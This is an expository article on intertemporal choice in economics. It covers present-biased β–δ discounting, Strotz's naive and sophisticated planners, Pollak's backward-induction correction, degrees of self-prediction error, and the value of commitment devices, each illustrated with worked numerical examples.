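# Commitment devices for agents that mispredict their own future choices

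## Why an agent departs from its own plan

Intertemporal choice is the study of decisions whose costs and benefits fall at different times, such as how much to save or when to start on unpleasant work. The standard economic model describes an agent (a person, a firm, or anything else that makes choices) that gives later outcomes less weight than earlier ones and picks the plan with the highest total value. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that such an agent, if free to reconsider, generally will not stick to its plan, even when everything it expected has come true. An agent that foresees this has a reason to bind itself in advance, using what economists call commitment devices.

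In a simple example, a task reduces the agent's utility, or how good or bad it finds an outcome, by 7 at date 1 and increases it by 10 at date 2. The agent gives present utility full weight and multiplies all later utility by 0.5.

| The agent stands at | The cost of 7 counts as | The reward of 10 counts as | The task is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 3.5 | 5 | +1.5 |
| Date 1 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

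So at date 0 the agent plans to do the task, but at date 1 it doesn't do it. The cost is still 7, the reward is still 10, and the agent still halves whatever is not immediate. At date 0 both the cost and the reward are in the future, so the agent halves both and the reward remains larger. At date 1 the cost is immediate, so the agent halves only the reward, to 5, which is less than the cost.

*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) gives the general condition, using the example of a person who would rather nap than exercise. Let c be the immediate cost, b the later benefit, and β (beta) the factor that the agent applies to everything that is not immediate. The agent plans the activity for tomorrow but refuses it today whenever b > c > βb. In the case above, this is 10 > 7 > 5. With β at 0.5 and a reward of 10, the agent does any task that costs less than 5 despite its present bias,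 and never plans one that costs more than 10. It plans and then refuses only tasks that cost between 5 and 10. A milder bias narrows this range. At β = 0.8, the reward counts as 8 at date 1, so the agent does the task that costs 7.

*Doing It Now or Later*, a 1999 paper on procrastination by O'Donoghue and Rabin, gives a more familiar version. People choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked on February 1, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 arrives, most would put the work off. The paper bases this claim on the reader's experience, not on an experiment. Anyone whose β is below 7/8 will switch to the eight hours.

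### The β–δ formula

Discounting means multiplying a later utility by a number below 1. The traditional method, exponential discounting, which Ericson and Laibson trace to Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson, multiplies by the same factor, δ (delta), once for each period of delay. An outcome one period away gets the weight δ, and an outcome two periods away gets δ².

Exponential discounting can make an agent very impatient, but it cannot produce the reversal in the table. Suppose the agent discounts by δ = 0.5 per period and has no special factor for the present. At date 0 the task is worth −3.5 + 2.5 = −1, and at date 1 it is worth −7 + 5 = −2. The agent never planned to do it. At δ = 0.8 the two values are +0.8 and +1, so the agent plans the task and carries it out. Whatever δ is, the value at date 0 is just δ times the value at date 1, and the two always have the same sign. (Strotz proved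 the broader result that, where discounting depends on distance in time, only a constant rate guarantees that an agent confirms its earlier plans.)

To get a reversal, the model needs a second factor that treats the present as special. The usual formula is

U = u(now) + β × (sum of δ^k × u(k periods ahead))

- U is the total value that the agent puts on a course of action from where it stands now.
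- u is the utility of a single period.
- k counts the periods between now and that later period, so the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and onwards.
- δ is the long-run discount factor. It compounds: every further period of delay multiplies the weight by δ again.
- β is the present bias. It applies once to everything after the present moment, whether that lies one period off or fifty. A lower β means a stronger pull of the present, and β = 1 gives back exponential discounting.

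With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weights on successive periods are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. The weight falls sharply between now and the next period, then declines slowly, and the sharp first drop causes the reversal. Today, the agent gives the day after tomorrow 0.99 times the weight of tomorrow. When tomorrow becomes the present, that ratio drops to 0.594. Ericson and Laibson report that typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. The worked case sets δ to exactly 1, as O'Donoghue and Rabin also do, so β alone causes the reversal there.

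Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, originally wrote the formula to describe saving across generations, not weak will. Each generation decides how much to consume and how much to leave to its heirs, so u(now) is the utility of the living generation and the later terms belong to its descendants. Phelps and Pollak called the case β = 1 "perfect altruism". *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (Fels and Zeckhauser, 2008) explains that a generation in this case weighs itself against the next exactly as it weighs any later generation against the one after. If β is below 1, the generation puts some extra weight on itself. (Older papers sometimes swap the letters, and Fels and Zeckhauser write δ for what is now β.)

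A generation can decide how much capital to pass on but not what its heirs do with it, so its choice depends on what it expects them to do. *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (Arrow, 1995) describes this as a game among successive generations. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applies the same formula to one consumer at successive dates. As a modelling convenience, economists therefore speak of an agent's "selves", each in control of one period. Laibson called the discounting "quasi-hyperbolic" because it imitates the hyperbola-shaped curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later of people.

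Giving the present extra weight is not necessarily a mistake. Arrow thought that a generation may reasonably favour itself, since morality does not oblige it to sacrifice itself completely for its descendants. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused preferences" for the wider family of models because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. Under the formula, an agent with β = 0.5 may know all the facts and calculate correctly at every date, and still drop its plan.

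The time at which the agent feels each cost and benefit matters a great deal. Ericson and Laibson point out that receiving a fully expected salary payment on Friday rather than Monday changes nothing for someone with enough cash to cover the weekend, because the money may arrive sooner without any pleasure coming sooner. They also note that the usual account of exercise (pain now, health later) is reversed for the presumably rare people who love how it feels. With the same β, those people should exercise too much.

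### Other reasons for dropping a plan

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it chooses a plan and later prefers to abandon it, though nothing unexpected has happened. That last condition is important because agents drop plans for many reasons, most of which involve no conflict between their earlier and later preferences.

The most common reason an agent departs from its plan is new information. Suppose the agent discovers at date 1 that the task will cost 12 instead of 7, and sensibly gives up. If asked at date 0 what to do at a cost of 12, it would also have chosen to drop the task, because the value of doing it would be 0.5 × (10 − 12) = −1. Its earlier and later preferences agree once the circumstances are specified. Ericson and Laibson's definition therefore compares what an agent wants at an earlier date for a given later situation with what it wants when that situation arrives.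 The situation includes everything relevant, even a twisted ankle on the day of a planned run. Preferences are dynamically inconsistent only if they differ between the two dates for the same situation.

Present bias also differs from a change of taste that nobody could foresee. An agent might lose interest in the reward between date 0 and date 1, so that its value falls from 10 to 3. An observer could not have predicted this from the agent's preferences at date 0. With present bias, an observer who knew that β was 0.5 could have computed the −2 in advance, and so could the agent. Strotz made the same distinction. In his account, the agent abandons yesterday's plan without any unexpected change in its tastes or knowledge, because it now applies a new discount function, "the old one shifted forward in time".

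An agent may also depart from its plan because the plan rested on a factual mistake, and this cause is the hardest to distinguish from the others in practice. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, imagine a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training run to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Perhaps she rightly thinks the run is worthwhile and expects to give too much weight to her immediate discomfort once she is running. Or perhaps she has forgotten how much running hurts, in which case she is better informed when she wants to stop at mile six than when she signed, and the contract holds her to a bad forecast. She signs in both cases, so an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell which explanation is right. Bryan and colleagues remark that the literature rarely discusses the second possibility, though it seems natural that someone in the middle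 of a run knows more about how much it hurts.

The two call for different remedies. Better information would fix Rachel's forgetfulness, but it wouldn't help the agent in the worked case, which already has all the information there is. Some cases are hard to classify. An agent might discount at a constant rate but perceive long stretches of time as shorter than they are, and its preferences would then reverse much as they do under present bias. Ericson and Laibson compare this to an optical illusion, because an agent that learns of it would try to correct its perception and would have no obvious wish to restrict its later choices.

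### Binding one's later choices

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that removes later options or makes them less attractive, with no other benefit to the agent. Bryan and colleagues add that its main purpose must be to help the agent carry out a plan that the agent's own behavior puts at risk. As they admit, this definition depends on motive, which can't be read from the terms of a deal. For example, a person may buy a long gym membership to force themselves to go or because the price is good. Bitter varnish that stops a person biting their nails is a commitment device, but pink varnish probably is not. Some people also commit themselves by buying less, such as one chocolate bar instead of a box.

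Strotz already noted that an agent can bind itself irrevocably or can arrange a penalty for its future self. A hard commitment removes an option altogether. An everyday example is a savings account that allows no withdrawals before a set date. A penalty commitment leaves the option open at a price, as American retirement accounts do: savers who take money out before the age of 59½ generally pay 10% of the withdrawal on top of any income tax. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*, set the two side by side in experiments, with accounts that charged 10% or 20% for early withdrawal and accounts that forbade it, and they treat the outright ban as an infinite penalty. (The vocabulary varies. Bryan and colleagues use "hard" for any device with serious economic consequences, fines included, and "soft" for one whose costs are merely psychological.)

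Retirement accounts also show why the definition needs the words "no other benefit". They carry tax advantages, so a saver with no self-control problem may well want one. The same caution applies to a figure in Laibson's paper. At the end of 1994, American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets, more than two-thirds of it in forms that are hard to turn into cash quickly, such as pensions, houses and land. Laibson argues that all such assets provide some commitment, like the goose that lays golden eggs but is worth little if killed. He also grants that people hold them for other reasons, including high returns. A house is also somewhere to live, so the figure measures how much commitment was available but not how much people wanted.

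Agents also bind themselves in order to influence other people. A general burns the bridge behind her army so that the enemy will know her soldiers cannot retreat. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which answers any nuclear attack by destroying everything, works the same way and can deter only those who have heard of it. Ericson and Laibson contrast the general with a smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. Flushing them works just as well if nobody else ever finds out. Motives can also be mixed, as when a saver locks money away partly to keep it from relatives who would ask for it. The smoker's problem arises from dynamic inconsistency, whereas the general's belongs to the theory of conflict and bargaining.

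Whether a device helps or harms an agent depends on whose view of the outcome counts, since the agent at date 0 and the agent at date 1 disagree. The usual standard is the agent's long-run preferences, which it holds before any option is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider this the natural perspective in most situations but concede that welfare comparisons for such agents are problematic in principle. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver 2024), a set of lecture slides on their model, defines the measure as reward minus cost, without β. The task is then worth 10 − 7 = 3, so a device that gets it done at no extra cost helps the agent by 3. A device that forced the agent to do a task with the same reward and a cost of 12 would harm it by 2. Economists dispute whether the long-run preferences should override those of the agent at date 1, who knows everything the agent at date 0 knew,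 but the long-run measure is the working convention for "help" and "harm" until that dispute is examined.

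## Strotz's naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

The agent in the worked case could only do its task or drop it. In Strotz's model, a consumer has a stock K at date 0 and decides how fast to use it up before a final date T. Strotz gives the example of a man rationing fresh water on an ocean voyage. The stock earns no interest, and the consumer faces no uncertainty.

Standing at date τ (tau), the consumer ranks plans by

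Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) dt, taken over all dates t from 0 to T

- C(t) is the rate of consumption at date t.
- u is the utility of that consumption. It may also depend on the calendar date.
- λ (lambda) is the weight on date t. It depends only on how far t lies from the present date τ, and λ(0) = 1.
- The integral adds up the weighted utilities. The β–δ formula does the same for separate periods, with λ taking the values 1, βδ, βδ² and so on.

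Strotz separates u from λ because a date can matter for two reasons. A person may look forward to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday. This preference belongs in u and doesn't change as the day approaches. Or he may care little about September 26 because it is months away, which belongs in λ, and the weight will probably rise as the day gets closer. Earlier economists had commonly overlooked this distinction, which matters only when the present date moves.

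### Why only exponential discounting keeps a plan alive

At date 0, the best plan makes λ(t) × u′(t) the same at every date, where u′ (marginal utility) is the gain from consuming slightly more. If one date had a higher value than another, the consumer could do better by moving some consumption to it. At date τ, the consumer solves the problem again with the remaining stock. The best plan now makes λ(t − τ) × u′(t) the same at every remaining date.

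The old plan meets this new condition only if λ(t) and λ(t − τ) stay in a fixed ratio for all the remaining dates. Because this must hold for every τ, λ must shrink by the same percentage per unit of time at every distance. Only the exponential function, λ(t) = k^t, has this property. Conversely, if λ is exponential, the passage of time multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, which can't change the ranking of plans. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

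A discount curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens also leads the consumer to depart from the original plan, much as β does. With λ(t) = 1/(1 + t) and t in years, the consumer in year 0 gives year 1 1.5 times the weight of year 2. When year 1 arrives, it gets twice the weight of year 2, so the consumer moves some of the consumption planned for year 2 to year 1.

The theorem assumes that the weight on a date depends only on its distance from the present. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, drops this assumption and gives the condition that the weight on date s, seen from date t, must equal σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ. A consumer who always counts 1958 at half of 1957, and 1959 at nine-tenths of 1958, satisfies it. This consumer's discount rate is far from constant, but the relative weights of calendar years don't change as time passes,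 so the consumer has no reason to change the plan.

### The spendthrift

An agent outside the harmony case may not notice the conflict. It repeatedly makes the plan that looks best now, follows it for a moment, and then replans. It therefore consumes only what each plan prescribes for its first moment, and completes none of the plans. Tyson repeats an earlier verdict that such behaviour, in retrospect, "makes no sense from any point of view".

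Strotz called this agent a spendthrift. The name fits if λ falls steeply at first, because the agent then keeps consuming more than it had planned. If λ rose with distance, an agent with the same failure of foresight would be a miser who forever postpones a planned expense. A spendthrift in this sense overspends relative to its own plans, so it may still save more than a consistent but very impatient consumer. The labels "naive" and "sophisticated" apparently come from Robert Pollak, who also co-wrote the saving model behind the β–δ formula.

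Strotz supposed that most people are born with a λ that overvalues the near future. As evidence he pointed to resolutions that begin "starting next", to used cars sold with no payment due for two months, and to the US Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough from the day they enlisted. These anecdotes are suggestive, but his case was weaker when he explained pay-day sprees and high birth rates among poorer Americans in the same way. The sociologists he cited attributed such behaviour to the insecurity of low and irregular incomes, and Strotz had no data to distinguish between the two explanations.

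### Binding oneself, or planning around oneself

An agent that has learned to distrust its future behaviour may try to constrain it in advance, which Strotz called the strategy of precommitment. His examples include Christmas Clubs (savings plans for holiday spending) and insurance policies, whose returns are often too low to justify them otherwise. He took his own annual salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He called joining the army "perhaps the supreme device open to most people", except possibly for marriage. He expected people to regret such steps later, at least for a moment, because an agent that never wanted to escape would have had no reason to bind itself.

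Precommitment in Strotz's sense can also favour the present. He counted a worker who is always in debt as precommitting, since a loan gives pleasure now and obliges the worker to repay it later. A contract to save a fixed sum each month instead divides consumption among future dates before any of them arrives.

If nothing is uncertain, a sophisticated agent in conflict with itself always prefers precommitment. Strotz therefore thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more. His answer was that they face risk and uncertainty about both their future tastes and their future opportunities. Someone who has locked up their savings can't spend them on an operation or a good investment, and people will give something up to keep such options open. He considered this "of overwhelming importance", but his model assumes certainty, so it can't show when flexibility is worth more than binding.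 Later economists modelled that trade-off. Strotz's own spendthrift also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that an agent that doesn't foresee any conflict has no reason to look for a commitment device. Low demand for commitment may therefore reflect either prudence or a lack of self-knowledge.

When the sophisticated agent can't bind itself, it can still look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which Strotz called consistent planning. He replaced the true λ with an exponential curve that falls at λ's present rate. An agent that maximises using this curve never has reason to revise its plan. Strotz believed that parents and social pressure teach people to do something like this, and he called the result thrift.

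### Pollak's correction

Strotz's method uses the slope of λ at a single point and ignores the rest of the curve. As a result, his "thrifty" planner can use up its stock faster than his spendthrift, the naive agent. Suppose that λ(t) = 1/(1 + t), the horizon is nine years, and utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At present λ is falling at a rate of 100% a year. The thrifty planner applies this rate to the whole nine years and uses up 63% of its stock in the first year. The naive agent, whose plans take account of the whole curve, uses up 36%.

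Pollak identified the mistake in 1968. Encarnacion, in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, describes his alternative, which starts from the end:

1. Take the last date at which the agent can revise its plan. For every stock that might remain, find the path that the agent will prefer from there on.
2. Go back to the previous decision date. Consider only paths that end in the way found in step 1, and choose the best of them by the preferences of that earlier date.
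3. Repeat until date 0.

Pollak then let the number of decision dates grow without limit. With logarithmic utility, his procedure gives the same path as naive planning. Pollak concluded that Strotz's solution was wrong because it gives a different path. Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

The error comes from a constraint in Strotz's derivation. He lets the agent control its consumption during a short interval, but fixes the total for that interval and all consumption after it. The agent can therefore only rearrange consumption within the interval and never decides how much to leave for later. In a footnote, Strotz mentioned a version in which the agent chooses one period's consumption at a time. He found it "more complex and less fruitful" and had not finished working it out, but later economists built their models on it.

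Working backwards from the last decision is called backward induction. It treats the agent's successive selves as players in a game, each of whom correctly predicts what the later ones will do. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player makes its best choice in every situation that could arise, given the later players' choices.

Encarnacion objected that Pollak's procedure restricts the later selves to certain paths, which amounts to precommitment and makes consistent planning unnecessary. But the procedure leaves the later selves free and restricts the earlier self to plans that they will want to carry out. Encarnacion's own solution again replaces λ with an exponential curve, this time keeping the present's original share of the total weight. He does not explain what would stop an agent from going back to its true λ the next day, which was the original problem.

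### When there is no best plan

Backward induction can also fail, because an agent that predicts itself perfectly may have no best choice, as Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari found in 1973. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give an example with four dates, β = 0.5 and δ = 1, in which utility equals the amount consumed.

At date 1, the agent picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ. At date 2, it can consume 0.4 and be sure of 1 at both date 3 and date 4, or it can consume 1 and leave a choice for date 3. If it leaves the choice, it can consume γ at date 3 and nothing at date 4, or nothing at date 3 and 1 at date 4.

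| | γ above 0.5 | γ at 0.5 or below |
|---|---|---|
| If date 3 has a choice, the agent | takes γ, since waiting is worth only 0.5 | waits for the 1 |
| At date 2, consuming 1 is worth | at most 1.4 | 1.5 |
| At date 2, consuming 0.4 is worth | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Consumption at dates 2, 3 and 4 | 0.4, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Value of the whole path at date 1 | 2.2 − γ | 2 − γ |

At date 1, the agent wants γ to be as small as possible but still above 0.5. Choosing 0.51 gives it a value of 1.69 and 0.501 gives it 1.699, but exactly 0.5 gives it only 1.5. Whatever number above 0.5 it picks, a slightly smaller one would be better.

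The problem arises when γ is exactly 0.5, because the agent at date 3 is then indifferent between taking γ and waiting. The date-2 self wants it to wait, while the date-1 self wants it to take γ. The usual definition of consistent planning settles ties in favour of the self at the date just before, and Gul and Pesendorfer note that any other rule based only on past consumption leads to similar contradictions. Peleg and Yaari restored a solution by letting later choices also depend on which options the agent had faced earlier, but a tiny change in the options can then cause a large jump in behaviour. The problem disappears if there are finitely many possible amounts, for example if the agent must consume in whole cents.

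In other cases there is more than one solution. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, note that under standard assumptions the naive agent's choice is unique, while the sophisticated agent's need not be, even with three periods. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that subgame perfection is not enough to solve the planning problem and proposes a stricter requirement. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, study the game in continuous time and suggest that non-constant discount rates leave the long-run steady state undetermined. So an observer who knows that an agent predicts itself correctly cannot always work out what it will do, because more than one forecast may be self-confirming.

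### A cake in three periods

In a simple problem without these complications, an agent with logarithmic utility, β = 0.5 and δ = 1 divides a cake among dates 1, 2 and 3.

| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan at date 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| What the naive agent eats | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| What the sophisticated agent eats | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

With logarithmic utility, the agent divides the cake in proportion to its weights. At date 1 the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the plan in the first row. At date 2, half the cake is left and the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the agent eats two-thirds of the remainder.

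The sophisticated agent sees this coming. If it leaves an amount R after date 1, it expects to eat 2R/3 at date 2 and R/3 at date 3. Its value at date 1 is

log(1 − R) + 0.5 × [log(2R/3) + log(R/3)]

This equals log(1 − R) + log R plus a constant, and is highest when R is 1/2. The naive agent expects an even split, so log(R/2) appears twice inside its brackets. That changes only the constant, so the naive agent also leaves half the cake. The sophisticated agent knows that its later self will divide the remainder badly by the standards of date 1, but with logarithmic utility that knowledge gives it no reason to leave more or less.

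At date 1, the planned split is worth −2.08 to the agent, and the split that will actually happen is worth −2.14. Following the plan with a cake about 2.9% smaller would also be worth −2.14, so the sophisticated agent would give up as much as 2.9% of the cake for a commitment device that binds it to the plan. The naive agent suffers the same loss but would give up nothing for the device, because it expects to follow the plan anyway.

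An earlier device would be worth more. At date 0, before any eating, β discounts utility from all three dates equally, so the agent wants to eat a third of the cake at each. A sophisticated agent would give up as much as 9.1% of the cake to commit to that division. By date 1, it wants to eat half the cake immediately and would commit only to how the rest is split between dates 2 and 3.

An observer who saw only what the agents ate couldn't tell them apart, or even detect a conflict. Selden and Wei show that in cases like this, an agent whose preferences never change would consume exactly the same amounts. Here, that agent would attach fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 to the three dates.

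Gul and Pesendorfer look instead at how an agent chooses between sets of options. An agent that prefers a set without a certain option must expect to take that option if it is available. They also give a test of whether the agent's expectations are right: removing an option that it would not have chosen should make no difference to it. Suppose that at date 2 the agent can divide the remaining half of the cake either evenly or two-thirds to one-third, and someone proposes to abolish the even split. The sophisticated agent doesn't mind, because it would never have picked the even split. The naive agent objects to losing it, though it would not have picked it either. (An agent that foresees some of the conflict but underestimates it falls between these two types, and Strotz's scheme has no place for it.)

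### Which agent saves more

An agent that knows about its present bias does not necessarily save more than one that doesn't, as the cake example shows. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) worked out what happens when utility is not logarithmic. They use the utility function c^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ), where a higher θ (theta) makes the agent less willing to accept uneven consumption over time. Logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1.

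They proved that the sophisticated agent saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive agent if θ is above 1, and a smaller share if θ is below 1. In the last two periods the shares are always equal. Applying their formulas to the cake, still with β = 0.5, gives these figures:

| θ | Naive agent eats at date 1 | Sophisticated agent eats at date 1 | Sophisticated agent would pay to bind its date-1 plan |
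|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 69.0% | 3.3% of the cake |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% | 1.7% |

The sophisticated agent has a reason to save less, because its later self will misallocate part of whatever it leaves, and a reason to save more, because it will otherwise have too little to consume at date 3. With logarithmic utility the two reasons cancel out. An agent that strongly dislikes uneven consumption worries more about the shortage, so it saves more. Groneck and colleagues warn that this familiar explanation is incomplete, since the naive agent also responds to its present bias. In their proof, which agent saves more depends only on whether the function x^θ curves upwards or downwards. The discount factors affect the size of the difference but not which agent saves more, even when the agents give the future too much weight.

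Groneck and colleagues cite estimates of θ on both sides of 1, around 2 in macroeconomic studies and near 0.5 in work on financial markets. In their simulation of a whole life with θ = 2, the sophisticated agent consumes 0.8% less than the naive one at the start and 1.4% more at the end. With θ = 0.5, the differences are much larger and the naive agent saves more. Campaigns that try to raise saving by making people aware of their own inconsistency could therefore lead some of them to save less if they have no commitment device.

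The result still holds if the agent invests in assets with uncertain returns, but it fails with borrowing limits or uncertain wages. In the basic model, each self consumes a fixed share of what it receives, so an earlier self can't affect that share. If wages at the last date are uncertain, the share consumed at date 2 depends on how much wealth the agent has left. The sophisticated agent can then influence its later behaviour through the amount it saves. The naive agent sees no need to do this, so the two behave differently even with logarithmic utility.

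## Degrees of error in predicting oneself

Many people seem to fall between Strotz's naive and sophisticated agents, since they know they put things off but still expect to do better next time. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, describe such an agent by its true present bias, β, and its believed present bias, β̂ (beta-hat), which is the β it expects all its later selves to have. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, a naive agent has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive agent has a β̂ between β and 1.

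The partially naive agent is certain of its β̂, but wrong. If β is 0.5, an agent won't do the task with an immediate effort of 7 and a later reward of 10, because 0.5 × 10 is less than 7. An agent with β̂ = 0.8 wrongly expects to do it, because 0.8 × 10 is more than 7. An agent with β̂ = 0.6 correctly expects not to do it, although it also underestimates its bias. In a single yes-or-no choice, the error in β̂ therefore either leaves the forecast correct or makes it completely wrong.

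Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, measure this error with a probability instead. Their agent's preferences are certain to change between signing a contract and acting, but the agent believes they will stay the same with probability p. The agent is sophisticated if p is 0 and naive if p is 1. This measure doesn't depend on the β–δ formula, so it also applies to a casino visitor who wants to play one game and, after playing it, wants ten more.

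The two measures imply different attitudes to commitment. At date 0, getting the task done is worth 1.5 to the agent. With β̂ = 0.8, it would give up nothing for a device that forces it to do the task, and with β̂ = 0.6 it would give up as much as 1.5. An agent with p = 0.8 thinks it has a 20% chance of needing the device, so it would give up at most 0.3. That amount rises smoothly as p falls, whereas it jumps from 0 to 1.5 as β̂ falls.

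An agent can also be too pessimistic, with β̂ below β. If β is 0.8 and β̂ is 0.6, the agent expects to drop the task but would in fact do it, since 8 is more than 7. It would give up as much as 2.4 for a device that does not change its choice.

### Choosing on the basis of a forecast

To work out what any of these agents will do, O'Donoghue and Rabin use what they call a perception-perfect strategy. It specifies an action for every date, including dates that the agent may never reach, and each action must be the best one by the preferences of that date, given what the agent then believes it will do later. With a final date, there are two steps:

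1. Work backwards from the last date as if the agent were sophisticated and had a present bias of β̂. This gives the agent's forecast of its own behaviour.
2. At each date, use the true β to compare acting now with what the forecast says will happen if the agent waits.

A sophisticated agent correctly forecasts its own behaviour, which results in consistent planning. O'Donoghue and Rabin also require that the forecast for a given date stay the same as that date approaches, so any mistake must come from a wrong β̂.

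Their 1999 paper applies the idea to two four-date examples, both with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In one, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the immediate loss of utility is 3, 5, 8 or 13. The reward for the report comes later and is always the same, so only these losses affect the choice. An agent without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday.

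| | Cost of acting now | If it waits, the naive agent expects | If it waits, the sophisticated agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1 | 3 | to act at date 2, which counts as 2.5, so it waits | to act at date 2, which counts as 2.5, so it waits |
| Date 2 | 5 | to act at date 3, which counts as 4, so it waits | to act at date 4, which counts as 6.5, so it acts |
| Date 3 | 8 | to act at date 4, which counts as 6.5, so it waits | to act at date 4, which counts as 6.5, so it would wait |

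The naive agent writes the report at date 4 and misses the best film. The sophisticated agent delays only once. It knows that if it waited at date 2, it would delay again at date 3, so it writes the report at date 2.

In the other example, the person has a coupon for one of the same four films. Seeing a film brings an immediate reward of 3, 5, 8 or 13 and has no cost. An agent without present bias waits for the film at date 4.

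| | Value of going now | If it waits, the naive agent expects | If it waits, the sophisticated agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1 | 3 | to go at date 4, which counts as 6.5, so it waits | to go at date 2, which counts as 2.5, so it goes |
| Date 2 | 5 | to go at date 4, which counts as 6.5, so it waits | to go at date 3, which counts as 4, so it would go |
| Date 3 | 8 | to go at date 4, which counts as 6.5, so it goes | to go at date 4, which counts as 6.5, so it would go |

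The naive agent sees the film worth 8, while the sophisticated agent, which predicts itself perfectly, sees the worst film. The sophisticated agent knows it would give in at date 3, which makes it not worth waiting at date 2, and therefore not at date 1 either. At date 1 it would commit to seeing the last film, which it values at 6.5, but it has no way to bind itself. Without a commitment device, an agent can end up worse off for predicting its own choices correctly.

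The same method shows what happens at other values of β̂, with the true β still at 0.5:

| β̂ | Writes the report at | Sees a film at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (pessimistic) | date 1 | date 1 |
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | date 2 | date 1 |
| 0.6 | date 2 | date 1 |
| 0.65 | date 4 | date 3 |
| 1 (naive) | date 4 | date 3 |

An agent with β̂ = 0.65 is much closer to the truth than a naive agent but behaves exactly the same way. The pessimist writes the report immediately, which is the best result by its long-run preferences, because it wrongly believes it would otherwise wait until date 4.

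O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in problems of this kind, where the agent acts exactly once, the sophisticated agent never acts later than the naive one. They also show how much harm a slight bias can do when no cost or reward is larger than X. With immediate costs, the sophisticated agent loses at most (1 − β)/β times X, or about 5% of X at β = 0.95. The naive agent can lose almost 2X, however close β is to 1, if there are enough dates on which to delay. With immediate rewards, the naive agent's loss stays small, but the sophisticated agent can lose almost 2X.

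These results depend on the agent having only one thing to do. Suppose the films at three dates are worth 6, 11 and 21. With one coupon, the sophisticated agent goes at date 1. With two coupons and at most one film per date, it skips date 1 because waiting forces it to use the coupons at dates 2 and 3, when the films are best. The naive agent uses its coupons at dates 1 and 2, since it expects at date 1 to save the second one for date 3. Here waiting works as a commitment device, and accurate self-prediction is an advantage again. O'Donoghue and Rabin also suspect that some uncertainty about β could weaken the tendency to act early, though they did not work this out.

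### How much harm a small error can do

With no deadline, a partially naive agent may never act. Suppose a task costs 10 once and then brings 4 a day forever, starting the next day, and that δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. An agent with β = 0.5 would rather do the task in two days than today, but would rather do it today than in three days. If it is sophisticated, it therefore does the task within the first three days. If it instead has β̂ = 0.6, it thinks its later selves will accept a delay of only one day. It concludes that if it waits today, it will do the task within the next two days, which it finds acceptable. It reasons the same way every day and never does the task.

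In this case a β̂ of 0.55 would be accurate enough to prevent the endless delay. But O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any β̂ above β, there is some task the agent will put off forever. If the daily benefit is 4.99 instead of 4, a β̂ of 0.501 is enough to cause endless delay. They acknowledge that deadlines or learning would usually end such a delay in practice.

In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) study how badly an agent can do on any task with a fixed end. They represent the task as a network of one-way links, each requiring some effort, which the agent must cross from start to finish. They compare the agent's total effort with that of the route requiring the least.

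A sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than 1/β times the minimum, however long the task, so with β = 0.5 it is at most twice the minimum. The proof works backwards from the finish. The agent's perceived cost counts immediate costs 1/β times and later costs in full. At any point, the agent could take the first step of the lowest-cost route. If its later selves keep within the limit, the perceived cost of this option is at most 1/β times the real cost of that route. The agent chooses an option with a perceived cost no higher than this, and the option's real cost can't exceed its perceived cost.

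Naive and partially naive agents have no such limit, and their costs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a partially naive agent has β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.6, and the cost of finishing is 1 today and rises by 80% with each delay. The agent always prefers to wait one more step, because 0.5 × 1.8 is less than 1, and always expects to act at the next step, because 0.6 × 1.8 is more than 1. If it finishes after ten delays, its cost is 357. A pessimistic agent's cost never exceeds 1/β̂ times the minimum. The worst case is therefore much milder for an agent that underestimates its future self-control than for one that overestimates it.

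Naive and sophisticated agents rank differently when they collect rewards instead of incurring costs. A naive agent always gets at least β times the highest possible total reward, while a sophisticated agent may get only an exponentially small fraction of it.

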